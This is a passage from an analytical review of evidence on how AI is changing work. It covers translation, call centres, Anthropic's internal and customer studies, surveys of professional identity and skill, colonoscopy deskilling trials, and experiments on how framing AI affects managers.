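The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with different levels of Google Translate use. Translator employment grew more slowly where use rose faster. They estimated that the United States would have gained about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The estimate covers jobs that were never created, rather than dismissals, and nearly all of the period came before ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues found that short freelance translation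 jobs declined after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests that the pressure has since increased.

Cheaper translation created demand for more of it, but software did the extra work. An early AI feature that translated listings on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent, according to research described by Fortune (2026). Few sellers would have paid a person to translate an advertisement for a second-hand camera, and they didn't need to once the software could do it.

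Growing demand for scans increases demand for radiologists because each additional scan still needs a doctor's signature. Translation differs mainly in that most additional work needs no human. The exceptions are texts that someone must be accountable for, such as court documents and drug leaflets, and texts whose readers care about style. Human translators are likely to keep more of that work, but it makes up only part of what the occupation used to do.

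### Call centres

In customer support, AI has mostly taken over routine calls. Whitehead (2026) reports in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer* that this leaves human agents with harder problems that take longer. The share of calls that AI handles can therefore be larger than the share of work it removes.

Suppose a call centre receives 70 routine calls of five minutes each and 30 difficult calls of 15 minutes each, for a total of 800 minutes. If AI handles 60 of the routine calls, people still have 500 minutes of work. AI takes 60 percent of the calls but only 37.5 percent of the time, and the average call handled by a person grows from 8 minutes to 12.5. A manager who judged agents by calls per hour would conclude that they had become slower.

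Employment figures for the industry seem to conflict:

| Source | Workers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call centre workers worldwide | −5.3% since December 2023 |
| Contact Center Pipeline | US customer service representatives | −3.7% since 2023 |
| The Straits Times | Philippine contact centre and business process workers | +3.7% in 2025 |

Global call center headcount fell year over year in eight consecutive quarters, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. These were the only year-over-year falls in 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries at about the time that AI chatbots spread.

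Revelio Labs also compared call centres in middle-income countries with other office work there. The two had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the difference. Causes other than AI remain possible, including the end of a pandemic boom in online shopping and the spread of self-service websites.

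The number of representatives in the United States fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures reported in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine also published an estimate that the true fall may be closer to 10 percent.

Contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This growth doesn't refute the global figure, partly because the Philippine industry association counts back-office work as well as calls. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan also warns that such totals can't isolate AI's effect, because companies may cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired more without AI.

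AI could even be one reason for the growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. An American company may find it easier to move support work to Manila if software helps agents there with their English, which would shift jobs from a rich country to a poorer one. But the association has cut its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an unrealistic goal, since the old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres may also make clients hesitate.

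Demand for support calls is unlikely to grow the way demand for scans has. *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a human handles it and pennies when an AI agent does, and argues that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed. People call because something has gone wrong, and companies would prefer they didn't need to. Easier access might encourage more calls, but AI could answer most of those too.

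The same essay mentions a few prominent companies that dismissed call centre staff and rehired them shortly afterwards. It attributes the reversals to technology that was not yet good enough and to customers' strong preference for people. Both problems may slow replacement, but the first is likely to shrink as AI agents improve. Large operators are planning for that. The call centre company TP aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

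Most of the decline so far could have happened without dismissals. Contact Center Pipeline puts annual turnover in American contact centres at 30 to 45 percent. A fall of 5.3 percent since late 2023 is about 2 percent a year, which employers could reach by leaving between one in 15 and one in 22 vacancies unfilled.

Call centre agents who leave don't usually move up. Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who moved on reached technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The number of other white-collar jobs in those countries is growing, but former call centre agents often can't get them.

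### Anthropic's own staff

These occupations mostly show the effects of narrow AI tools and chatbots. For agents, one of the most detailed accounts is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published in October 2026 by four of the company's researchers. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the researchers used personnel records, logs of AI use, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, job interview scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews with employees.

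Wilmers and colleagues found that juniors' share of technical hires at Anthropic had fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent since early 2025. Juniors' share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. The company also tripled in size, which headlines about it no longer needing juniors leave out. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that the figures are shares and that Anthropic still hires more technical staff than before.

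If Anthropic's technical departments also tripled, for example from 1,000 people to 3,000, the number of juniors in them would have doubled from 210 to 420, a third fewer than the 630 there would have been at the old share. A company that cut its junior share by the same proportion without growing would have lost a third of its junior positions.

There is fairly good evidence that AI contributed to weaker junior hiring. According to Wallstreetcn, the first internal discussions of needing fewer juniors took place in January 2026, in teams that used Claude heavily. By April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Junior numbers also grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. Advertisements for junior posts fell especially sharply from December 2025, the month after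 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a release that coincided with a jump in coding output on GitHub.

But a company that is becoming famous and rich this quickly can also attract experienced people who would once have turned it down, so it might have hired fewer juniors anyway. No similar company without AI exists for comparison.

Managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on field-specific technical knowledge. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed this to increased "returns on intuition" in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude can now do much of that work. This fits Autor and Thompson's model, in which carrying out a well-defined task was the expert part of a junior's job. It is unclear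 where the next generation of people with intuition will come from, a problem that Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, considers "unsurprising and depressing".

### Overseeing agents as a job

The Anthropic study's best-known figure is that agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August 2026. It counts only agents that employees direct, not those that run entirely by themselves. One person can run many agents at once, and an hour of an agent's time may produce anything from a finished program to something the person throws away, so the figure does not mean that agents did six-sevenths of the company's work.

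A year earlier, the use of Claude was much closer to collaboration. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents used Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves. Many expected to keep delegating more as models improved.

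Now the limit is human attention. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about complex systems, took the researchers' estimates of how long an employee would need to read one week of output from their agents, at 250 words a minute, and worked out some of them as shares of a 40-hour week:

| Department | Hours to read one week of output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
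| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers couldn't read all of the agents' output even if they spent all 168 hours of the week on it. Much of it is presumably not worth reading, such as an agent's notes to itself about a file it has opened. But somebody has to decide which parts matter, and an engineer can't do that without some way of seeing what the agents did.

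Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They write specifications for groups of agents, set one agent to review another's work, build tools that sort agents' requests, and give agents performance reviews. Infrastructure staff, who keep the company's computer systems running, spend the largest share of their time on it, 29 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s reporting, puts the share for employees in general at about 22 percent, more than double that of a year earlier.

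Meta-work is a new task in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, although people have always spent time managing other people. One difference is that agents are worse than people at judging when to interrupt. An engineer in the study compared them to a group of children in which one wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an old finding from research on automation in safety-critical systems that machines make poor team members when they lack information about what their operators are doing.

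Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for people accounts for 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions. One could read this as proof that people are indispensable, or as a strong incentive for the company to remove them from more of the process. Hochstein notes that the researchers don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle costs little compared with what the business may lose if a person approves the agent's work too quickly.

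The median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that employees now do more strategic work, which they need to discuss with each other. But the company has also tripled in size, which would probably have led to more meetings anyway.

Output also rose. Wallstreetcn reports that the amount of code each engineer submitted grew fivefold in six months. Wilmers and colleagues, who followed the same employees over time, found more sales per representative and more contracts processed, so those gains don't just reflect the arrival of better staff. Submitted code can overstate gains, however. Demirer and colleagues found in GitHub data that much of such an increase can disappear before a product is released.

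Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion that agents transform a company. It published the study while preparing to go public, and researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned its motives and framing. The figures on junior staff come from personnel records, which are harder to slant than an explanation of why the figures changed. Anthropic's staff are unusual even among programmers, because they have early access to the models and many of them build the models. The study is better evidence of what can happen when a company reorganises around agents than of what will happen at an insurer or a hospital.

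### Anthropic's customers

Three of the same researchers studied a wider range of workplaces through 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies included start-ups, manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms, publishers and a trucking business. The researchers kept the interviews anonymous and chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy.

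Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) attributes most of the reductions to companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third to companies not replacing people who resigned.

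The first kind of reduction is harder to verify. Unfilled vacancies can be counted, but the number of people a company would have hired without AI is only a manager's estimate. Managers who have paid for AI may also want to credit it with savings that came from a weak market. Still, they know their hiring plans better than an economist with payroll data, and they described the same pattern of fewer hires and few dismissals that appears in American payroll records.

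AI had this effect in different ways at two of the companies. One deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. This is ordinary automation, in which the AI took over most of a job that consisted largely of one task.

The other company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to write their own database queries. AI augmented the executives, who could get an answer without waiting for an analyst, and a record of their sessions might even show them working with the AI through several rounds. But the juniors' task moved to someone more senior, as in Gans's model of how jobs change when firms rebundle tasks. Neely points out that juniors learn to spot doubtful results by writing such queries themselves and defending them. An executive who never learned this may not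 notice when the AI has counted the same customers twice.

Anthropic distinguishes automation that managers impose, experiments that employees start themselves, and reorganisation around AI. MIT IPC's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an independent industry report, also contrasts top-down and bottom-up adoption. Anthropic's interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, although the people who call a reorganisation valuable are usually those who still work at the company. If they are right, this would help explain why time in meetings did not change in Microsoft's Copilot experiment.

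All 58 companies had bought Claude, so the sample leaves out firms that never tried AI or tried it and gave up. Anthropic could benefit from reporting large savings, which attract customers, and few layoffs, which reassure the public. Neely calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census", but adds that ServiceNow, a business software company, told investors much the same in October, when its finance chief said that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

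The low number of layoffs also depends on whom a company counts as staff. Faisal reports that the cuts affected contractors first, especially those overseas. An American company that cancels its contract with a call centre abroad has laid off none of its own employees, even if everyone who answered its calls loses their job.

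## Surveys and interviews on professional identity and skill

Teachers and translators can keep their job titles after AI has changed most of their daily work. Surveys and interviews are the main evidence on how people feel about such changes. They are weaker evidence on skill, because people often can't tell whether they are losing it, but a few studies of doctors have measured changes in skill directly.

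### How AI can threaten a professional identity

A professional identity is a person's sense of who they are, based on their expertise, standing and role at work. In an influential 2011 account, the management scholar Jennifer Petriglieri defined an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of potential harm to the "value, meanings, or enactment" of an identity.

A translator who now corrects machine drafts could suffer all three harms. Her clients may value her less because software writes the first draft. Being a translator may come to mean fixing errors rather than finding the right words. She may also have few chances to translate anything herself.

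*Epistemic Flux* (Dowsett, Maiden and van Werven, 2024) summarises Petriglieri's model of how people respond to threats to their identity. They judge how serious the threat is, then decide what to do about it. They can protect their existing identity, for instance by insisting that software will never handle poetry, or restructure it. Librarians restructured theirs when internet search arrived. They had seen themselves as masters of search, and came to see themselves as people who connect others with information.

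AI can threaten an identity by making people feel less competent, less in control of their work, less respected or more distant from colleagues. Mirbabaie, Brünker and colleagues (2022), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, tested several such causes in a survey of 303 workers, mostly in Britain, carried out before ChatGPT existed. For each cause, the table shows how many standard deviations higher a person's identity threat was if they scored one standard deviation higher on that cause, with the others held equal:

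| Possible cause | Link with identity threat |
|---|---|
| Loss of status | 0.55 |
| Changes to work | 0.20 |
| AI identity | −0.18 |
| Threat to job security | 0.11 (could be chance) |
| Loss of skills or expertise | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| Loss of autonomy | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Loss of control | −0.09 (could be chance) |

"AI identity" is how far people see using AI as part of who they are. Those who did so more felt less threatened.

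The result for status is less clear than it looks because the status questions partly measure competence. One statement was that "the introduction of AI will reduce my competences". This overlap may be why loss of skill seems to add nothing. The questions about changes to work asked whether AI would bring more tasks and responsibility, which suggests that people can feel threatened even when AI expands their job.

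Mirbabaie and colleagues also interviewed six managers. One suggested that AI might lower someone's status because a company has to make a process measurable before AI can take part in it, and the measurements may show that the person who used to do the work wasn't very good at it.

### Junior and senior software engineers

The same tool can threaten people differently depending on their experience. In *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024) surveyed 35 engineers and interviewed 11, six junior and five senior, at one medium-sized American software company in mid-2023. They asked how AI affected three psychological needs: to feel competent, to feel in control of one's own work, and to feel connected to colleagues.

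Junior engineers liked how quickly ChatGPT answered their questions, but worried about what they weren't learning. One tried to solve problems alone first, saying that going straight to ChatGPT "harms me in the long run". The senior engineers did not share this worry. Most thought their work was too specialised for AI to help much, although one said that jobs that used to take a week now took three or four days.

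Junior and senior programmers both felt AI threatened their control over their work. Juniors wanted to take pride in code they had written themselves. Seniors worried more about responsibility, since they would have to deal with code that juniors had pasted in without understanding it. This also strained relations between the two groups. Some seniors thought juniors used AI carelessly, and one junior thought older programmers were stuck in their ways. But juniors still wanted to learn from people, and one said a chatbot doesn't share the jokes and emotions that make a human teacher's lessons memorable.

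Junior and senior engineers both tended to think that AI would replace somebody else. A junior with more than three years' experience was worried about "people who come after me". Seniors mentioned juniors and customer support staff. One senior argued that AI could do little to reduce the need for people like him. He said that seniors spent 10 to 15 percent of the year mentoring, and that even if AI cut this to 5 percent, the time saved by 20 seniors would add up to only one job. His calculation leaves out the rest of seniors' work, including their own programming.

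Schmitt and colleagues interpret such remarks as ways of protecting an identity, but the beliefs behind them can still be true. American payroll records have since shown employment falling among the youngest software developers while holding steady among experienced ones. Other beliefs now look wrong. One junior employee who only wrote scripts couldn't imagine trusting code from an AI, but by April 2026 AI was writing most of the code changes at the company with the doubling target.

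The employer also influenced how engineers felt. Company policy barred them from using ChatGPT for official work, while management organised programming contests on generative AI. One junior engineer took the contests as a sign of excitement about the technology, and another felt pressure to use it.

### Designers, radiologists and coaches

Designers may feel the threat more strongly because AI can do the part of the work they care about most. Dowsett and colleagues interviewed 56 professional designers, whose main job is to come up with ideas that solve clients' problems. Generative AI also produces ideas, and anyone can use it. The designers felt that it challenged their expertise and made them less distinct from other creative professionals and from people with no design training. They also felt differently about their creative output when it came from AI.

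They did not clearly choose between protecting their identity and restructuring it. Their responses were mixed and sometimes contradictory, a state the paper calls "epistemic flux". This may be a real exception to Petriglieri's model, or it may be typical of the early stage of any large change. Researchers who studied other professions often collected or analysed their data years after the disruption, when people had settled on a story about it, so their studies may have missed this stage.

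Doctors also have reason to resist AI because they must answer for a judgement they can't inspect. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital before generative AI was in use. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' judgements and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly took the results into account, after working out how they related to their own findings. Those in the other two largely set them aside. A doctor who can't tell why the AI's result differs has a practical reason to ignore it, whether or not wounded pride also plays a part.

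Other professionals say that AI has made them more confident about what their profession is for. For *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* (2025), Butollo, Haase and colleagues interviewed experts in programming, science and coaching and surveyed people who use generative AI. They found that using and debating the technology helped people recognise and value the core of their profession, including the unwritten knowledge needed to prepare a piece of work and interpret the result. They conclude that human expertise is not losing importance.

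Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the professionals they studied don't believe it is. A coach who says that the real work is building trust may have discovered this by watching AI do the rest, or she may be protecting her identity by redefining the job as whatever AI can't yet do. She would say the same thing in an interview either way. One test is whether clients will pay for the part that remains, which some of the professionals doubted. They feared that automated "good-enough" versions of their services would become normal and hollow out their professions.

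### Writers who see AI as a collaborator, a rival or both

People can also see AI as a threat and a help at the same time. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers in the United States, including journalists, copywriters, technical writers and novelists. On separate scales, the writers rated how far they saw AI as a rival, with statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work", and how far they saw it as a collaborator. They also rated their productivity and job satisfaction, and said whether they put more or less effort into developing their skills than before they used AI.

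Writers who saw AI more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, while those who saw it more as a rival reported more effort to keep up their skills. According to the paper's abstract, collaboration also comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but its own results don't show this. Writers who felt more collaborative put no less effort into their skills overall, and slightly more into cognitive skills such as generating ideas. Writers who felt more rivalry were no less satisfied.

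Varanasi and colleagues then sorted the writers into four groups. The table compares three of them with the 65 writers who scored low on both scales, in points on a seven-point scale:

| How writers see AI | Writers | Upkeep of skills | Productivity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly as a collaborator | 108 | No clear difference | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| Mainly as a rival | 84 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
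| As both | 146 | +0.49 | +0.46 | No clear difference |

Writers who saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival did well on skills and productivity, but those who saw it mainly as a collaborator were even more productive. Varanasi and colleagues recommend balancing the two attitudes and suggest designing AI tools with some friction to encourage this balance.

This advice assumes that the attitudes cause the results, but the survey shows only a correlation at one point in time. Writers who were already satisfied may be more willing to see AI as a collaborator. The kind of work and the employer also matter. Poets and authors were more often in the rival group, while technical writers and search engine editors were more often in the collaborative ones, and 59 percent of those who saw AI as both rival and collaborator said their workplace encouraged its use. People who tend to agree with any statement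 in a questionnaire would also score high on rivalry, collaboration and most of the outcomes, which would make the combination look better than it is.

Even together with age, sex and education, the attitudes account for only about 11 percent of the differences between writers in productivity, 7 percent in upkeep of skills and 5 percent in satisfaction. The writers reported all three outcomes themselves, and METR's study of programmers showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity.

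The writers' comments are more informative about how skills might decline. Some stopped practising what they already did well, such as proofreading, because AI could do it. Others gave up on skills they had only half learned, because AI could do what they couldn't. The second group may have more to lose, because they have no earlier ability to return to. A healthcare copywriter whose agency required AI said it took some of the "spark" out of the process, so they no longer put in as much energy. Writers were also developing new skills, such as making AI text sound human and hiding the evidence that AI had written it.

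Evidence on satisfaction is also thin because one of the most prominent studies was discredited. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that AI had made materials scientists far more productive but left 82 percent of them less satisfied with their work. Newspapers and economists cited the paper widely, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the 82 percent figure should not count as evidence.

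### Why the people who delegate most are the most optimistic

In a survey published in June 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. People who handed over whole tasks more often were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security, chance of finding a new job, meaning at work, autonomy and contact with other people over the next year. The difference was largest for pay and for finding a job. If handing work to AI threatened people's identity, we would expect those who do it most to be the most pessimistic, which is the opposite of what the survey found.

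They were also more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. Across all respondents, 57 percent said this, and 68 percent said they learned more with AI. Heavy delegators reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. But Anthropic acknowledges that people can feel they are learning while they lose a skill, and that a skill can become more valuable even as a person gets worse at it.

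The larger difficulty is selection. People choose how much to delegate, and those who already like AI may choose to delegate more. Suppose a survey includes 100 enthusiasts, who delegate 60 percent of their sessions, and 100 doubters, who delegate 30 percent. If 70 of the enthusiasts and 40 of the doubters expect AI to raise their pay, the heavy delegators will be 30 percentage points more likely to expect higher pay, even if delegating has no effect on pay or opinions.

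Anthropic tried to control for enthusiasm by comparing people who had used Claude for equally long, assuming that early adopters are more enthusiastic. The results hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but time since joining is a rough measure of enthusiasm and doesn't measure job security at all. A senior engineer who delegates a lot may be optimistic because of her seniority rather than because she delegates.

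The survey also leaves out people who rarely use Claude or have stopped using it, including anyone who stopped because they lost the job they used it for. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers, and only 12 percent were women. Women handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations, so the sample under-represents a group that uses AI more collaboratively.

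Like the engineers in 2023, respondents worried more about others than about themselves. Only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38 percent of those, or about 4 percent of the whole sample, gave AI as a reason. But over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 percent chance of losing their job within the year. Payroll records suggest that companies have mostly hired fewer juniors instead of dismissing those they have, so respondents may be right that juniors are at risk but wrong to expect them to lose existing jobs. The optimism of heavy delegators is also compatible with harm to juniors, who may have previously done the delegated work.

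### What broader surveys add

Surveys that represent all workers are less affected by who chooses to use AI. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees and found that 18 percent thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. The figure was 23 percent in organisations that had adopted AI.

Contact with AI went with more worry in Gallup's survey and less in Anthropic's. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Gallup compared workplaces, where the employer usually decides whether to adopt AI, while Anthropic compared individuals who decide for themselves how to use it. Enthusiasts are likely to be a larger share of heavy users than of people whose employer has adopted AI. Gallup's comparison has a selection problem too, since the employers that adopt AI may be the ones with the jobs most exposed to it.

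Gallup did find a pattern like Anthropic's among people who use AI at work. In its 2026 data, 45 percent of those who used AI for one or two purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 90 percent of those who used it for at least seven. Using AI for more purposes may increase its benefits, but people also find more uses for a tool that has already helped them.

Other surveys sound much more alarming, partly because they ask different questions. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Americans feared in June that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, nearly three times Gallup's 18 percent. But Gallup asked only about respondents' own jobs, and about what was likely rather than what they feared could happen.

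Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), commissioned by the progressive policy group Groundwork Collaborative, covered 1,533 members of the American labour force in the same month. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse. According to the group's *New Groundwork Polling Shows Workers Not Sold on AI in the Workplace*, "worse" meant eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, and the alternative was that AI would free up time and help with harder tasks. Neither answer suits a professional who expects AI to do both.

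Professionals seem more hopeful about their own work than workers in general. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* reports that nearly half of the graduates in the Ipsos poll thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with about one in five people with a high school education or less. It also describes a Society for Human Resource Management survey of 5,875 workers, in which AI users said they saved about six hours a week but spent about four correcting what AI produced. If the six hours don't account for those corrections, the net saving is about two hours. Some of the work people enjoyed may also have turned into checking.

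Whether AI makes people work harder seems to depend on how they see it. In December 2025, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans (WashU, *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market*). Workers who saw AI as a complement to their work said they had increased their effort since it arrived, while those who saw it as a substitute did not. The researchers attribute this to AI taking over the easier tasks and leaving people more time for the hard ones, much as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism.

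Most respondents of every age also said they spent more time learning than before ChatGPT. Normally people invest less in learning as they get older. If experienced workers are now training themselves with AI, juniors face more competition just as AI takes over the routine tasks juniors used to learn from. Most respondents agreed that such tasks build the skills needed for more advanced work. The survey measures beliefs and reported effort, so it can't establish that anyone's skills have improved. "Complement" also describes only how workers see AI, and their employers may see it differently.

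### Whether doctors lose skills

To find out whether AI erodes a skill, researchers need to test people working without AI. The best-known attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

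In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. If AI caused the fall, then in about one patient in 17, doctors working without it missed an adenoma they would previously have found. All of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. The researchers told The Hospitalist that it occurred in several centres and among most of the doctors.

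The study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, for example if doctors preferred to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths. The researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, as it could for Alibaba's customer service agents. Sánchez, who reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning in October 2026, treats the study as a signal that needs further testing, not as proof that AI erodes skill.

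A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

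| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change from the first phase to the last. The unadjusted 36.3 percent in the last column may overstate any lasting benefit, because patients in that phase were older and more of them had symptoms. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

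The Norwegian trial is too small to settle the question. The odds fell by about 27 percent in the Polish study. The Norwegian estimates are compatible with a fall of up to 21 percent for less experienced doctors and 24 percent for experienced ones, so they only narrowly rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Because every doctor went through the phases in the same order, ordinary learning over nearly two years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

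The two studies may also both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less carefully on days without it, and later regain the habit of searching carefully. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability, but they could still miss adenomas in the meantime.

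The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from using the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years of AI use, but there too it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of experience.

Even if the Polish result is correct, a hospital might find more adenomas with AI than without it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviewed, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. If a hospital had that gain when doctors used AI and a loss of 6 points when they didn't, it would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 29 percent of examinations. But studies of everyday practice have found much smaller benefits for experienced doctors. With a gain of only 2 points, the hospital would need to use AI in more than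 75 percent of examinations.

Finding polyps is also a different skill from answering customers' questions. Customer-service agents who had followed an AI's suggestions still worked faster during AI outages, and they had been able to read and remember what it suggested. A marker on a screen shows a doctor where to look, but not how to search the rest of the bowel. Whether people learn from AI or come to depend on it may therefore vary with how much of its method they can see.

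All of these doctors had learned to work without AI first, so the studies don't test the junior engineers' worry about never acquiring a skill. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

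## Experiments on how AI is described: tool, teammate or threat

Like the survey of writers' attitudes to AI, surveys of employers can show only correlations, because a company chooses both its AI and how to describe it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Managers whose leaders described AI this way were more optimistic about it and keener to adopt it, but they were also more worried about their jobs and trusted their company less to use AI well.

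The way AI was described may have caused none of this, because organisations with AI agents on their charts were larger than the others, had managers who already used AI more often, and may have had more capable agents. At these organisations, 76 percent of managers said their organisation also described AI as a tool, so many employers use several descriptions at once.

Researchers can measure the effect of wording alone by giving all participants the same document, task or AI and choosing at random how to describe it to each one.

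### Threat: news about job losses

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested how managers respond to the replacement framing. In November 2025 they recruited about 2,000 people in the United States and Britain who supervised at least one employee. Each watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One covered research on AI's productivity gains, another covered evidence that AI could displace workers, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and staffing.

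The video on job losses cut managers' intention to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average on these measures. It also lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, which put about 58 percent of them below the control group's average.

After the video, managers planned for less AI and fewer people. Had they treated it as advice on cutting costs, they would have planned for more AI and fewer people. Merritt and colleagues found that the managers saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI, and that both changes contributed about equally to their reluctance to adopt it. Neither change explained the fall in staffing intentions. Managers who had expected to hire in the coming year pulled back most, which the researchers interpret as a preference for keeping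 things as they are.

Managers may also have felt callous saying they wanted more AI just after hearing that it puts people out of work. If so, their answers would overstate any change in their plans. But the same feeling should have made them more willing to argue for hiring, and the video had no detectable effect on that willingness.

The productivity video had no significant average effect. Over 70 percent of the managers already viewed AI positively, and more than half expected it to augment workers, while 13 percent expected it to displace them. The video on job losses therefore presented a view that most of them did not already hold. The productivity video did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams rarely used it, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

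Forecasts like Amodei's might therefore slow the adoption he warns about. They might also reduce hiring, but the evidence for that is weaker. American managers accounted for most of the fall in staffing intentions, and the experiment measured only what managers said they would do, minutes after watching a video.

### A different response in Japan

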